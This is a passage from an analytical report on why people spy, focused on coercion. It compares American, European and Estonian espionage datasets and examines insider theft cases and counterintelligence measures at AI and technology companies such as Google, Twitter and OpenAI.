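| 4 (Estonia convicts at Latvia's rate) | 51 | 4% |
| 19 (as in *Spies Among Us*) | 51 | 8% |
| 51 (half of the total, as in the earlier study) | 51 | 12% |

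A single European figure for coercion would therefore mean little unless it came with a breakdown by country.

### The smugglers and the FSB

The 20% in that example comes from a group of smugglers in Re:Baltica's *How smuggler helped Russia to catch Estonian officer* (2017), an investigation conducted with BuzzFeed News. Over two years, Estonian courts had convicted five men of spying for the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service. All five smuggled goods or people across the border. Four lived in Pskov, a nearby Russian city, and had both Russian and Estonian passports.

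Aleksander Toots, deputy head of the Estonian Internal Security Service (KAPO), said it was virtually impossible for such men to refuse. The FSB knew they were smugglers and could have them imprisoned in Russia. If they agreed, they could hope to protect their business. Each man signed an agreement and received cash, in some cases perhaps as little as 2,000 rubles (about $35). Re:Baltica concludes that money was not their motive.

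The FSB mostly made modest requests, for details of army bases, military vehicles and patrols. The exception was a task it gave Maksim Gruzdev, who lured KAPO officer Eston Kohver to the border in 2014 with the promise of an informant. Russian forces seized Kohver there and held him in a Moscow prison, and a Russian court sentenced him to 15 years for espionage. Russia exchanged him a year later for a KAPO officer who had spied for Moscow.

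Pavel Romanov, one of the five, fits the pattern less well. The FSB recruited him in 1994, when he was selling used Western cars in Chechnya and Russia needed people with local knowledge. He worked for it for 20 years. The investigation doesn't show that he was already smuggling across the Estonian border in 1994, or that anyone threatened him then, and he refuses to talk about it.

A coder following PERSEREC's rules would probably record coercion as the main motive of the other four and money as a secondary one. A coder who went by payment alone would put all five under money. Any of the smugglers listed in *Spies Among Us* would presumably be among the 41 who were paid.

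If the five are among the 20 people ICDS counted up to 2019, then four or five of the 20 (20% to 25%) spied under threat of prison, compared with 3% in PERSEREC's recent cohort. A gap this wide would arise by chance only about one time in 40.

But most of the Americans volunteered, whereas the FSB approached the smugglers. A fairer comparison is with Americans whom a foreign intelligence service recruited, and the Estonians do not stand out from that group. In the 2002 edition, coercion was a motive for seven of those 32 recruits, or 22%, almost the same as the Estonian share. In the recent cohort, it was a motive for at most two of about 16.

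The evidence for the threats comes mainly from Toots and his colleagues. They had prosecuted these men and had no obvious reason to excuse them, so their account is more believable than a defendant's plea. But Estonian officials also want people whom the FSB approaches to come forward, and stories of blackmail support the message that going to KAPO is safer than dealing with Russia. The Washington Times (2026) calls Estonia's open door for such people an effective deterrent. Estonian officials may therefore describe threats more readily than officials in a country that deals with its spies quietly, though this doesn't make the threats untrue.

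### Does physical reach make coercion more common?

In the documented cases, the government coercing the spy could usually arrest them on the spot, so it did not need to threaten their relatives. The four smugglers lived in Russia, the Estonian officer faced the rape allegation there, and Roy Rhodes, the American sergeant whom Soviet intelligence trapped in the 1950s, was stationed in Moscow.

In its *Annual Review 2025-2026* (2026), KAPO describes how the FSB looks for such people. Plainclothes officers of the FSB's border service question travelers at the crossings about the purpose of their trip, their relatives in Russia and the address where they will stay. They are particularly interested in smugglers, bus and truck drivers, people with links to Ukraine and the families of Estonian law enforcement officials. KAPO explains that the answers, including those about relatives, help the FSB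 find people again later. It does not say that the officers use them for threats.

The review does include one case involving relatives, that of Stanislav Matlak, a Ukrainian citizen who had lived in Estonia with his family since 2019. In 2017 the FSB had detained him on suspicion of smuggling at a crossing in eastern Ukraine, then questioned and released him. It contacted him again in 2023, unaware that he had moved, and reminded him of the questioning. He then bought anonymous Estonian SIM cards for an FSB officer, who used the numbers to open messaging accounts for other operations. He received nothing for this. KAPO attributes his cooperation to concern for relatives and property in Russia and in occupied parts of Ukraine, though it adds that he had no moral reservations.

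Matlak resembles Ronald Humphrey, the American whose family could not leave Vietnam. The FSB had power over people Matlak cared about, but KAPO's account contains no explicit threat, so a coder could justify classifying his motive as either coercion or ingratiation. A dataset of convictions would not include him, because Estonia expelled him and handed him to the Ukrainian authorities. KAPO lists nine agents apprehended in Estonia; seven were convicted and two were expelled. The profiles of the other eight give no motive.

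Ukraine should provide the clearest test of these motives, since Russia occupies part of the country and many Ukrainians have family on the other side. Røseth says that many people there are forced to cooperate, either because they have family ties to Russia or because a handler tricks them into a task that seems harmless and then uses it against them. Someone tricked this way may begin for money and continue under threat. This is what one would expect, but it is one researcher's impression and is not based on a count of cases.

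ICDS's 2024 commentary *Russian Intelligence and Western Counterintelligence* observes that Russians living in the West have mostly kept quiet about the war in Ukraine, partly because they approve of it and partly because they fear for themselves or for relatives at home. It suggests that this fear could make them relatively easy to recruit by threat. The worry is reasonable, but keeping quiet about a war is very different from spying, and the commentary doesn't cite anyone whom Russia recruited this way.

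A service's physical reach may also change the kind of spying it can get through threats. Charney and Irvin stress that coerced agents are unreliable, which matters a great deal if the agent is a senior official whom the service hopes to run for years, but much less if the task is to count trucks. Estonians call the smugglers "trash-fish", too small to matter, and the FSB can replace one who gets caught. An interviewee told The Washington Times that the recruiters don't study people for the long term but just start "threatening them, treating them like garbage". KAPO adds that FSB officers can earn recognition by forwarding trivial reports from their sources, so even a reluctant and useless informant has some value to the officer who recruited him.

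Russian services can also get cheap labor without threatening recruits or having power over them. They recruit through Telegram, sometimes paying in cryptocurrency, and in 2025 they used minors for sabotage.

Coercion is probably more common where a state can arrest the person it wants to recruit. The Estonian cases support this but don't show how much more common it is, because nobody has published how many people cross the border, how many of them the FSB threatens and how many refuse. KAPO does record individual approaches. At the end of 2025, a member of Estonia's volunteer defense force in Narva reported a suspicious Facebook message from someone claiming to work for Russian media. A count of such reports, divided into offers and threats, would be more informative than another list of convictions.

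### The cases closest to company staff

The European spies resemble a private company's staff more than PERSEREC's do, because a smaller share of them had security clearances. According to the Breached.company summary, slightly less than half of the 70 European spies had one, compared with 22 of the 35 people whose status was known in PERSEREC's recent cohort as of 2008. The other Europeans include what the study calls specialists, such as electricians, interpreters and researchers, who had useful access but no clearance.

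Few of the 70 seem to have spied on companies, though. Russia, which accounts for two-thirds of them, mostly wanted military, political and infrastructure information. The summary associates science, technology and intellectual property with China, which accounts for only six cases.

One European case that does involve a company is that of Alexey Nikiforov, a Russian citizen who took a job at a green technology firm in Denmark after doctoral studies at the Technical University of Denmark. He gave sensitive information from the firm to an intelligence officer at the Russian embassy, who paid him in cash. He also played the balalaika in a band at the Russia House, a cultural center, and mixed with openly pro-Kremlin Russians. A Danish court convicted him of espionage, but ICDS says it is unknown how far ideology or money drove him.

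PERSEREC's cases have become slightly more like those in private companies. Herbig reports that growing shares of American offenders were contractors, held jobs unrelated to their espionage, or had no clearance. Among those without a clearance, the businessmen Tai Shen Kuo and John Joungwoong Yai are the closest to private-sector cases, but neither stole from a technology company he worked for. None of the 13 uncleared people in PERSEREC's recent cohort in 2008 had coercion as the main motive.

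PERSEREC's only economic espionage offender began before 1980, and the law against economic espionage dates from 1996, so the offense must have continued for about 17 years or been discovered very late. Neither this case nor the export cases can show how often people who steal from companies act for money, loyalty or another motive.

### Who benefited, and why the person did it

Lists of trade-secret cases tend to be clearer about who gained from a theft than about why the thief did it. The law encourages this because prosecutors charging economic espionage under the Economic Espionage Act must show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or something it controls. They don't have to show whether the defendant acted out of greed, patriotism or fear. If the secrets went to a private competitor, prosecutors can charge theft of trade secrets instead,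 which also depends on who would benefit.

A count of such cases can therefore show how often China benefited, for example, but not how often people acted out of loyalty to China. An engineer may take designs to a Chinese firm only for a better salary, but if the state owns the firm, the case can look like espionage for China.

*Countering Insider Theft of National Security Technology* (2025), by the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), an American industry association, cites a review of 865 cases of espionage, economic espionage and illegal technology exports linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Chinese universities or professors were involved in more than 60 of them, or about 7%. INSA says that the prospect of professional gain in China's academic system motivates most research theft from American universities, and that the Chinese government and universities encourage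 it.

Under PERSEREC's categories, stealing technology to advance a career would count as recognition or ego, perhaps with money as well. If cases were sorted by beneficiary, the same thefts would count as spying for China. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a government can offer careers to get technology, and the researchers who accept may not all care about its aims.

INSA's claim about careers concerns universities, where a publication or a professorship is the usual reward. A company employee might be more interested in a salary or a share in a new business. INSA does not give figures for how many thefts were motivated by career gain or by anything else. It also describes China placing its own collectors in companies and university programs. Like the Cuban agents in Florida, these people are on assignment from the start, so their motives are little help in explaining why an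 ordinary employee might steal.

INSA's paper uses "coercion" in a different sense, to mean pressure on foreign companies in China to hand over intellectual property or train Chinese counterparts in return for doing business there. Such cases involve no threat to an employee or an employee's family, so adding them to a count of coerced spies would mix two separate problems.

Company cases are also easier to miss than government ones. INSA reports that many small firms and universities don't see themselves as targets, and that no single American agency is responsible for insider theft outside classified work. A firm that discovers a theft can dismiss the employee or sue without involving a prosecutor, and then nobody outside the firm may ever ask about motive. A threatened employee who simply resigned would leave even less of a record.

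### Uneven prosecution and foreign ties

Prosecutors' choices about whom to charge can distort a count of foreign ties, just as they distort the European map. From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a program aimed at economic espionage and the theft of research for China. Critics accused it of singling out scientists of Chinese descent. When the department ended the program, its head of national security said he had not seen bias in the decisions to bring cases, but accepted that grouping the cases under that name had helped create a perception of bias.

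If prosecutors were biased against people with ties to China, such ties would look more common among trade-secret thieves than they are. For example, if 30 of 100 thieves have ties to China, and prosecutors charge 40% of those 30 but only 20% of the other 70, they will charge 12 people with ties to China and 14 without. Such ties would then appear in 46% of the prosecutions but only 30% of the thefts. Similarly, the Cato Institute's rate of commercial spying is 5.8 times as high for the foreign-born as for the native-born, but that ratio would shrink to 2.9 if the authorities were twice as likely to catch and charge a foreign-born thief.

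Different rates of prosecution need not reflect prejudice, but they would still make the prosecutions overstate the share of all thieves who have foreign ties. If China's government recruits mainly among people who speak Chinese or have worked there, investigators who follow its recruiting efforts will find mostly such people. A thief who takes secrets to a foreign state may also do more damage than one who takes them to a local firm, which is a legitimate reason to give the case priority. Giving such cases priority would distort the count as much as prejudice would.

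One way to look for bias is to compare how cases end. If prosecutors accept weaker evidence against people of Chinese descent, more of those cases should end in dismissal or acquittal than cases against other defendants. Similar rates would be evidence against bias, but not conclusive, because an innocent person may accept a plea bargain to avoid the risk of a long sentence. The comparison would also leave out cases that prosecutors never brought.

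Lists that include only cases linked to one country have a more basic problem. All 865 cases in the review that INSA cites are linked to China, so the list can't be used to estimate what share of all technology thefts have such a link.

Estonia shows that the distortion can also go the other way. Three of the seven convicted agents in KAPO's review were not Estonian citizens, and neither were the two agents Estonia expelled. Including the expelled agents raises the share of foreigners from three in seven to five in nine. The numbers are tiny, but the reason for the difference applies to other countries too, since a country can expel a foreigner without a trial but not its own citizen.

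Overprosecuting people with ties to China would probably raise the count of coercion cases, because it would fill the case lists with people whose relatives a foreign government could threaten. If such threats were common and the court records mentioned them, they should show up in these lists. But a list that doesn't record motive can't be used to check this.

### The datasets compared

The table includes only lists with some information about motive, plus the Cato dataset for comparison. A blank means the row's source gives no figure or category. The American and European shares are not directly comparable because PERSEREC includes people who were not convicted of espionage, and the European lists depend on which countries prosecute.

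| Dataset | Population | Period | Size | Motive categories | Coerced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSEREC, all cohorts | US citizens, espionage-related offenses | Began 1947–2015 | 209 | Seven, ranked for each person | 11 (5%) |
| PERSEREC, recent cohort | The same | Began 1990–2015 | 67 | Seven, ranked for each person | 2 (3%) |
| *Spies Among Us*, as summarized by Science Norway | People convicted of espionage in 20 European countries | 2008–2024 | 70 | Money, ideology, coercion, ego | Some |
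| Smugglers described by Re:Baltica | People convicted in Estonia of spying for Russia | About 2015–2017 | 5 | None; a security official's account | 4 or 5 |
| Agents listed by KAPO | People convicted or expelled by Estonia | Mostly 2025 | 9 | None; motive described for one person | |
| Review cited by INSA | Espionage, trade-secret and export cases linked to China | | 865 | | |
| Cato Institute | Foreign-born and native-born spies on US soil | 1990–2019 | 1,485 | | |

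## What motives appear in cases at AI and technology companies?

Eight insiders have faced charges or a civil claim in five prominent cases at American technology companies. Juries convicted two of them, Linwei Ding of Google and Ahmad Abouammo of Twitter, and both seem to have acted mainly for money. Too little is public about the other six to assign a motive. Published accounts of the five cases do not mention threats against any of the eight or pressure through their relatives.

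### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he began his thefts three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centers use to train large AI models, and included chip designs meant to reduce Google's dependence on Nvidia.

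According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. He discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup, then founded his own and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning.

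In January 2026 a San Francisco jury found former Google engineer Ding guilty on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, let the theft convictions stand but threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in the government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that by October Ding was appealing his remaining convictions.

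Money is the most obvious code for the defendant's motive. When the U.S. Department of Justice first charged him, it said he was "secretly working to enrich himself" and two Chinese companies. Recognition is a reasonable secondary code, since one startup might have made him its chief technology officer and the other made him chief executive.

The evidence for divided loyalties is weaker. Ding stressed China's national AI policies to investors, and he told a talent program run by the Shanghai city government that he planned to help China gain internationally competitive computing power. But a founder seeking money from a city government has good reason to say that, whether or not he believes it.

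Chhabria's ruling removes what had looked like an official finding that Ding spied for China. It doesn't settle his motive, because the legal test is whom he meant to benefit, not why he took the files. A researcher who coded the case in the spring of 2026 would have recorded economic espionage and would now have to change the entry. Some accounts are out of date. In November, *China's spy network in the Golden State* (Winton and Jarvie, 2026) still counted Ding among Chinese spies.

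In October, the State Department sanctioned Ding's company and four investment entities under a law aimed at foreigners who take part in or profit from major thefts of trade secrets. The sanctions are therefore not evidence that he worked for the Chinese state.

### Saudi Arabia's recruits at Twitter

The Twitter case is the clearest example of a government recruiting a technology company's employees. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot* names the employees as Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah. Prosecutors accused them of looking up private information in users' accounts and passing it to Saudi officials. The third defendant, Ahmed Almutairi, did not work at Twitter, so he isn't one of the eight insiders.

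The Saudi government wanted information about users rather than technology. Those users included dissidents and critics of the government, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. AI companies also hold private data about their users, so a foreign government could want something from their staff even if it had no interest in their models.

A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022, and the court later scheduled a re-sentencing for June 2025. Prosecutors had also charged him with giving the FBI false documents about payments from a Saudi official. Payment alone is weak evidence of motive, but it is the only evidence in his case, so a coder would almost certainly record his motive as money. The department's summaries contain no comparable evidence for Alzabarah.

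### The recorder at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Kanchwala (2026), in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*, describes the criminal complaint against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. The complaint alleges that he had no authority to attend meetings in the room, that he went in on October 5 and appeared to look behind the television, and that security staff found a second, similar recorder in his bag the same day. The authorities arrested him on October 9.

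Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications, and prosecutors have not charged him with acting for a foreign government. They say they found hundreds of audio files on his computer and are still investigating what he meant to do with them. OpenAI said after the arrest that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or removed model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), source code or customer data.

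The suspicion about Saudi Arabia comes from a memo in which prosecutors asked the court to keep Alfozan in jail. According to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026), the memo describes frequent messages between Alfozan and a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join an AI initiative in the kingdom. When the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. He also said he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. Investigators found a note titled "Riyadh tasks" that listed finding a job for his wife and getting a Saudi passport for his son. The memo also alleges that a Saudi military official paid for his family's flight after the arrest.

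A magistrate judge released him on a $1 million bond on November 24. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the judge cited insufficient evidence that the engineer was spying for the Saudi government. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, arguing that his Saudi ties gave him an incentive to flee. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) gives December 3 as the hearing date. His trial is due to start on January 20, 2027, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026).

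The only defensible code for Alfozan's motive is "unknown" until a court hears evidence that links the messages to any recording he may have made of a meeting room. The job offer could suggest money or ambition, and the "100" could suggest loyalty, but they would explain why he might move to Riyadh, not why he would record the room.

The paid flight was a favor, and it is the only reported act by a foreign government toward an insider's family in the five cases. A favor to relatives can carry an implied threat, as Hungary's offer to help Janos Szmolka's mother did, but nothing published about Alfozan suggests a threat.

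### Files sent to Iran, and a move to a rival

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* announces the indictment of three engineers, Samaneh Ghandali, Mohammadjavad Khosravi and Soroor Ghandali. Prosecutors accuse them of conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies and of moving confidential data to unauthorized locations, including Iran. The secrets included information on processor security and cryptography.

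The charges are theft of trade secrets and obstruction of justice, not economic espionage, so prosecutors don't have to prove that Iran's government benefited. The allegation, if true, would show that the engineers had some link to Iran, but not whether they wanted money, wanted to help the country or had some private reason for keeping files there.

The dispute between xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and OpenAI does not involve a foreign government. xAI alleges that one of its engineers took proprietary code and joined OpenAI, which then used the code. According to ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, OpenAI says the engineer acted alone and the company gained nothing. xAI can win its civil suit without proving the engineer's motive. A better job could suggest that the motive was money or ambition, but many engineers change employers without stealing code.

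### The motive codes

PERSEREC's rules would exclude at least Ding and Alfozan, who are not U.S. citizens. The divided loyalties code also fits foreign nationals poorly, since they may never have owed the United States any loyalty. The table applies the seven codes anyway, as a coder might without the citizenship rule.

| Insider | What was taken, and for whom | Status | Motive code | Evidence for the code |
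|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | AI chip and data center secrets, for startups in China | Convicted of theft of trade secrets; acquitted of economic espionage; appealing | Money; recognition secondary | His own startup; talks about a senior post at another |
| Ahmad Abouammo, Twitter | Users' private data, for Saudi officials | Convicted | Money | Payments from a Saudi official |
| Ali Alzabarah, Twitter | Users' private data, allegedly for Saudi officials | Charged | Unknown | None |
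| Three engineers, Google and other companies | Allegedly processor security and cryptography secrets; data sent to Iran, beneficiary unclear | Charged | Unknown | None; the destination is not a motive |
| Former xAI engineer | Allegedly source code; xAI says OpenAI benefited, OpenAI denies it | Civil claim | Unknown | None beyond the change of employer |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Allegedly recordings of executive meetings; beneficiary unknown | Charged; pleaded not guilty | Unknown | Saudi job offers, not shown to be connected to the recorder |

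The lack of any reported threat is the strongest evidence against coercion for Ding and Abouammo, whose cases went to trial. Either man could have helped his defense by showing that someone had forced him, unless he was protecting relatives. The evidence is much weaker for the others, because three of the cases have produced no public trial evidence, and the prosecutors and companies pursuing them have little need to look for a threat.

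### Why these cases can't yield a rate

Calculating a theft rate requires a count of all the thefts, or a fair sample of them, and a count of the staff who could have committed them. Neither exists for AI companies. These five cases are public because someone noticed the theft and prosecutors, a company or the press thought it worth pursuing. OpenAI's staff found a physical object behind a television, but they might never have noticed a colleague who remembered what he heard.

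Even if the eight were a random sample, they would be too few to show that coercion is rare. By the calculation used earlier for PERSEREC's recent cohort, zero coerced people among eight is compatible with a true share of up to 31%, and that assumes the six unknown motives were not coercion. Only two of the eight have a motive code, and zero out of two is compatible with a share of up to 78%. One new case with a documented threat would raise the coerced share of coded insiders from zero to a third.

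The number of known cases also depends on how many prosecutors are looking for them. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), an Indian news agency's summary of a *New York Times* report of December 2, describes the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the Justice and Commerce Departments set up in 2023 to fight technology theft. The strike force had charged 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024, and the Trump administration later disbanded it. Its closure could mean fewer known cases, though the administration has since announced a new task force on the misuse of advanced AI that could bring more to light.

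### What companies and officials say they fear

In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Their assessment concerns the threat as a whole and is not evidence of why any particular employee would help China.

The *Times* used court records and more than 20 interviews, and found that the threat came from Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as well as from China. An engineer in Google's AI division told the newspaper that a woman had approached him at a gym in New York, claimed to come from a town near where he grew up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He reported her, and Google's security team later told him she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account.

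PERSEREC's database leaves out events like this one, in which an approach failed because the target reported it. It isn't a documented case of coercion. If the woman was a spy, she might have wanted to blackmail the engineer, as a foreign service did to Irvin Scarbeck, or to win his affection, as the KGB's recruiter did with Clayton Lonetree. She might also have wanted only to hear about his work.

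A member of Google's security team estimated that suspected "honey-trap" incidents, in which a spy uses romance or sex to get close to a target, had nearly doubled in a year. The IANS summary of the *Times* report gives no numbers, so the increase could be a few cases or hundreds, and some of it may reflect staff reporting strangers more readily. According to the summary, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google advised employees in 2026 to take precautions such as avoiding strangers at conferences and not drinking alone in hotel bars.

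Published accounts of the five cases describe payments, startups and job offers, but no seduction. Companies may be preparing for the wrong approach, or romantic approaches may mostly fail or stay secret. A retired Los Angeles police intelligence chief quoted by Winton and Jarvie lists the weaknesses China exploits as "sex, money, ego and ambition". Ding's case fits the last three fairly well.

Companies are also spending a good deal on protection. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, cites data from Revelio Labs, a firm that tracks hiring:

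| Counterintelligence hires | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | | | 16 |

Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. The numbers are good evidence that the companies are worried, but a growing company hires more of every kind of staff. Its security team may also grow because of one scandal or a customer's demands. The new staff could also raise the number of known cases by finding more of them.

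The warning closest to coercion comes from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that Anthropic warns in the filing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. Anthropic also says that people using false identities have already applied for its jobs and that it expects more of them, but it describes pressure on staff only as a possibility. Companies that sell shares have to tell investors about serious risks, and they tend to list possible harms broadly because investors may sue over one they left out.

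The best-documented case of a government targeting technology staff involves an outsider. In November 2026 federal prosecutors announced charges against Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian. *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley* (Durns, 2026), an opinion article that draws on the Justice Department's account, reports that he allegedly followed employees of Palantir, a defense technology company, and watched their homes. The FBI found a notebook with ten handwritten addresses and an assessment of the employees' strengths and weaknesses. Such notes would be useful for bribing or befriending an employee as well as for threatening one. D'iu is charged with acting as an unregistered foreign agent, fraud and interstate stalking, but not with blackmailing or recruiting anyone.

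The allegations of Chinese espionage involving Nvidia, which were already public when prosecutors announced the charges against D'iu, don't add a case either. China denies them, and Ma reports that Nvidia's board doesn't think company secrets were compromised.

Defense contractors have something closer to a regular count of foreign approaches. IANS reports that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees security at cleared companies, identified about 2,900 incidents in fiscal 2025 in which foreign entities sought sensitive information or technology, up from more than 2,700 in its previous report. Reports of suspicious contacts fell over the same period from about 32,000 to just over 22,000, so the number of reports alone would have been a misleading guide to the number of approaches. These figures cover cleared contractors and universities, not AI companies specifically,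 and the IANS summary doesn't separate threats from offers.

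## Which findings carry over to the staff of AI companies?

Coercion played a part in 3% of the recent cases in PERSEREC's database, but an AI company has no reason to expect the same share among its insiders. PERSEREC counts only US citizens, and most of those whose clearance status is known had passed a background investigation that covered their relatives abroad. AI companies hire from many countries and have no comparable process. The findings that depend least on the makeup of the staff carry over much better than the percentages.

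### Where AI researchers come from

Nobody seems to have published a count of AI company staff by nationality or by where their relatives live. The available figures cover groups that overlap with those staff.

The newest figures come from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. Its researchers traced more than 10,000 people who had papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the most selective in the field, and took the country of each person's first degree as their origin. Among those working in the United States, the share with a first degree from China was four percentage points higher than in 2022. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* gives the 2022 share as 38%, so the 2025 share should be about 42%.

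The study's other numbers allow a rough check. Among the authors, 57% took their first degree in China, and 31% of that group, or nearly 18% of all authors, now work elsewhere. American institutions employ 34% of all authors. Even if everyone who left China had gone to the United States, they would make up only 52% of the researchers there, so 42% is plausible but 60% would be too high.

These authors include university researchers, and few of them come from companies that keep their work secret. The country where someone took their first degree is also a poor guide to where their family lives. Someone who left China at ten and took her first degree at Stanford counts as American, though her grandparents may still live in Chengdu.

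Other figures cover smaller or broader groups. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that the 11 researchers Meta named for its new Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were all immigrants, seven of them from China. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, puts the foreign-born share of college-educated tech workers in Silicon Valley at roughly 70%, but most of those workers don't build AI models. *Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI* (2025), by the think tank IFP, found that 25 of 42 leading American AI startups had at least one immigrant founder. One example is Jack Clark of Anthropic, who comes from Britain. Foreign birth alone is a poor indicator of whether a hostile government could reach someone's family.

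### How the two workforces differ

The table gives the likely direct effect of each difference on the share of thefts with each motive, compared with recent American spies. These entries are judgments. "Unclear" means that the difference could raise or lower the share, and a blank means no obvious direct effect.

| At AI companies | Coercion | Loyalty | Money | Ego |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No official screening for relatives abroad | Higher | Higher | | |
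| Many foreign nationals | Higher | Higher | | |
| High pay and company shares | | | Unclear | Higher |
| Legal jobs at rivals | Lower | Lower | Unclear | Unclear |
| Weaker loyalty to an employer than to a country | Lower | | Higher | Higher |
| China as the main adversary | Unclear | Unclear | Higher | Higher |
| More monitoring of computers than of people | | | Higher | |
| No general duty to report foreign contacts | Higher | | | |

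Government screening may lower the share of coerced spies by keeping out people whom a foreign state could easily threaten. American employment law generally forbids companies to reject applicants for their national origin, so people with parents in Beijing are probably more common at AI companies than at the Pentagon. People with a strong attachment to China probably are too, so both coercion and divided loyalty should be more common motives for spying at AI companies than in government.

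Among PERSEREC's recent cases, divided loyalties were a motive for 74% of the naturalized citizens, 30% of the native-born and 45% overall. If half of the thieves at AI companies were foreign-born and had this motive as often as the naturalized spies, and the other half had it as often as the native-born spies, the overall figure would be 52%, which is a fairly small increase. The real increase could be larger, because many foreign engineers, unlike naturalized citizens, have not chosen to become American.

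Spying pays badly by the standards of an AI company. Herbig counts four people who became millionaires from it, all of whom began before 1990. Since then, only 12 people have made between $10,000 and $100,000. A well-paid engineer is less likely to need such sums or to have the debts that pushed many American spies into selling secrets. Unvested shares also give employees a reason not to spy, at least until they vest. But a startup built on stolen technology could be worth far more than what a handler would pay. And someone who already has money may care more about running a laboratory or a company, which would make ego a more likely motive.

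Unlike a CIA analyst, an AI researcher can legally take everything she knows, though not the files, to a competitor for a higher salary. This gives people with a grievance or a political objection an alternative to espionage. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, announced in October 2025 that he had left Anthropic for Google, partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a security threat.

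Someone who wants to help China can also go and work there. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China offered few opportunities to work at the forefront of AI five or ten years ago, but its companies and universities have since caught up. Carnegie analyst Matt Sheehan followed 100 Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still in the United States and ten had returned to China. A Hoover Institution study of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, found 13 researchers who had spent at least five years in the United States, most of whom had returned to China.

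None of this requires theft, so loyalty should motivate a smaller share of thefts. Coercion should too, since a threatened employee can resign and take a job with less access. The effect on theft for money is harder to guess. A rival's job offer is a legal way to earn more, but rivals are also potential buyers of stolen code, as xAI alleges of OpenAI.

Most people would probably find it easier to betray a company than a country, and an engineer who takes code from one American firm to another need not feel that he has betrayed his country at all. This weaker loyalty mainly adds thefts by people with weak motives, such as a bonus or a better title. A man whose brother is in danger has a strong reason to comply whether he is betraying a company or a country. The number of coerced thefts might therefore hardly change, while their share of all thefts fell.

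**The main adversary has changed.** The Soviet Union was the ultimate recipient for 87% of the spies who began before 1980 and 75% of those who began in the 1980s. In Herbig's 2008 figures, only 15% of those who began later sent anything to Russia, while the share for Asian countries had grown from 5% to 26%. *Safeguarding Academia*, a 2025 bulletin from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which leads American counterintelligence, calls China the broadest and most active espionage threat to the United States. It describes Chinese recruiters offering researchers salaries, research funding, subsidized housing and free education for their families. Such offers should make money and ego more likely motives.

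The best-documented coercion cases involve the Soviet bloc, so they are weak evidence about Chinese methods. China's government has power over far more relatives of AI researchers than Russia's does, but that is not evidence that it has threatened anyone. Metz and Tan report that many Chinese researchers are wary of leaving the United States because American officials might not let them back in. An engineer who never returns to China can't be arrested there, as the Estonian smugglers could be in Russia, but the government could still put pressure on his parents.

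Continuing checks on staff with security clearances cover their finances, but a company can monitor its computers more easily than its employees' bank accounts. Financial checks should deter people who sell secrets more than people who act from loyalty or fear, so a workforce without these checks should have more theft for money. A system that flags unusual downloads works about equally well against every motive. Coerced thieves have no unexplained money, which helps them evade financial checks but not download monitoring. If companies catch thieves mainly through download monitoring, their known cases should therefore be more representative of thieves' motives than the government's cases are.

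Monitoring inside companies may still be patchy. Linwei Ding copied files at Google for about a year. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that researchers want AI companies to control employees' access to sensitive information more tightly. Tighter control would probably reduce thefts of every kind without much changing the share attributed to each motive.

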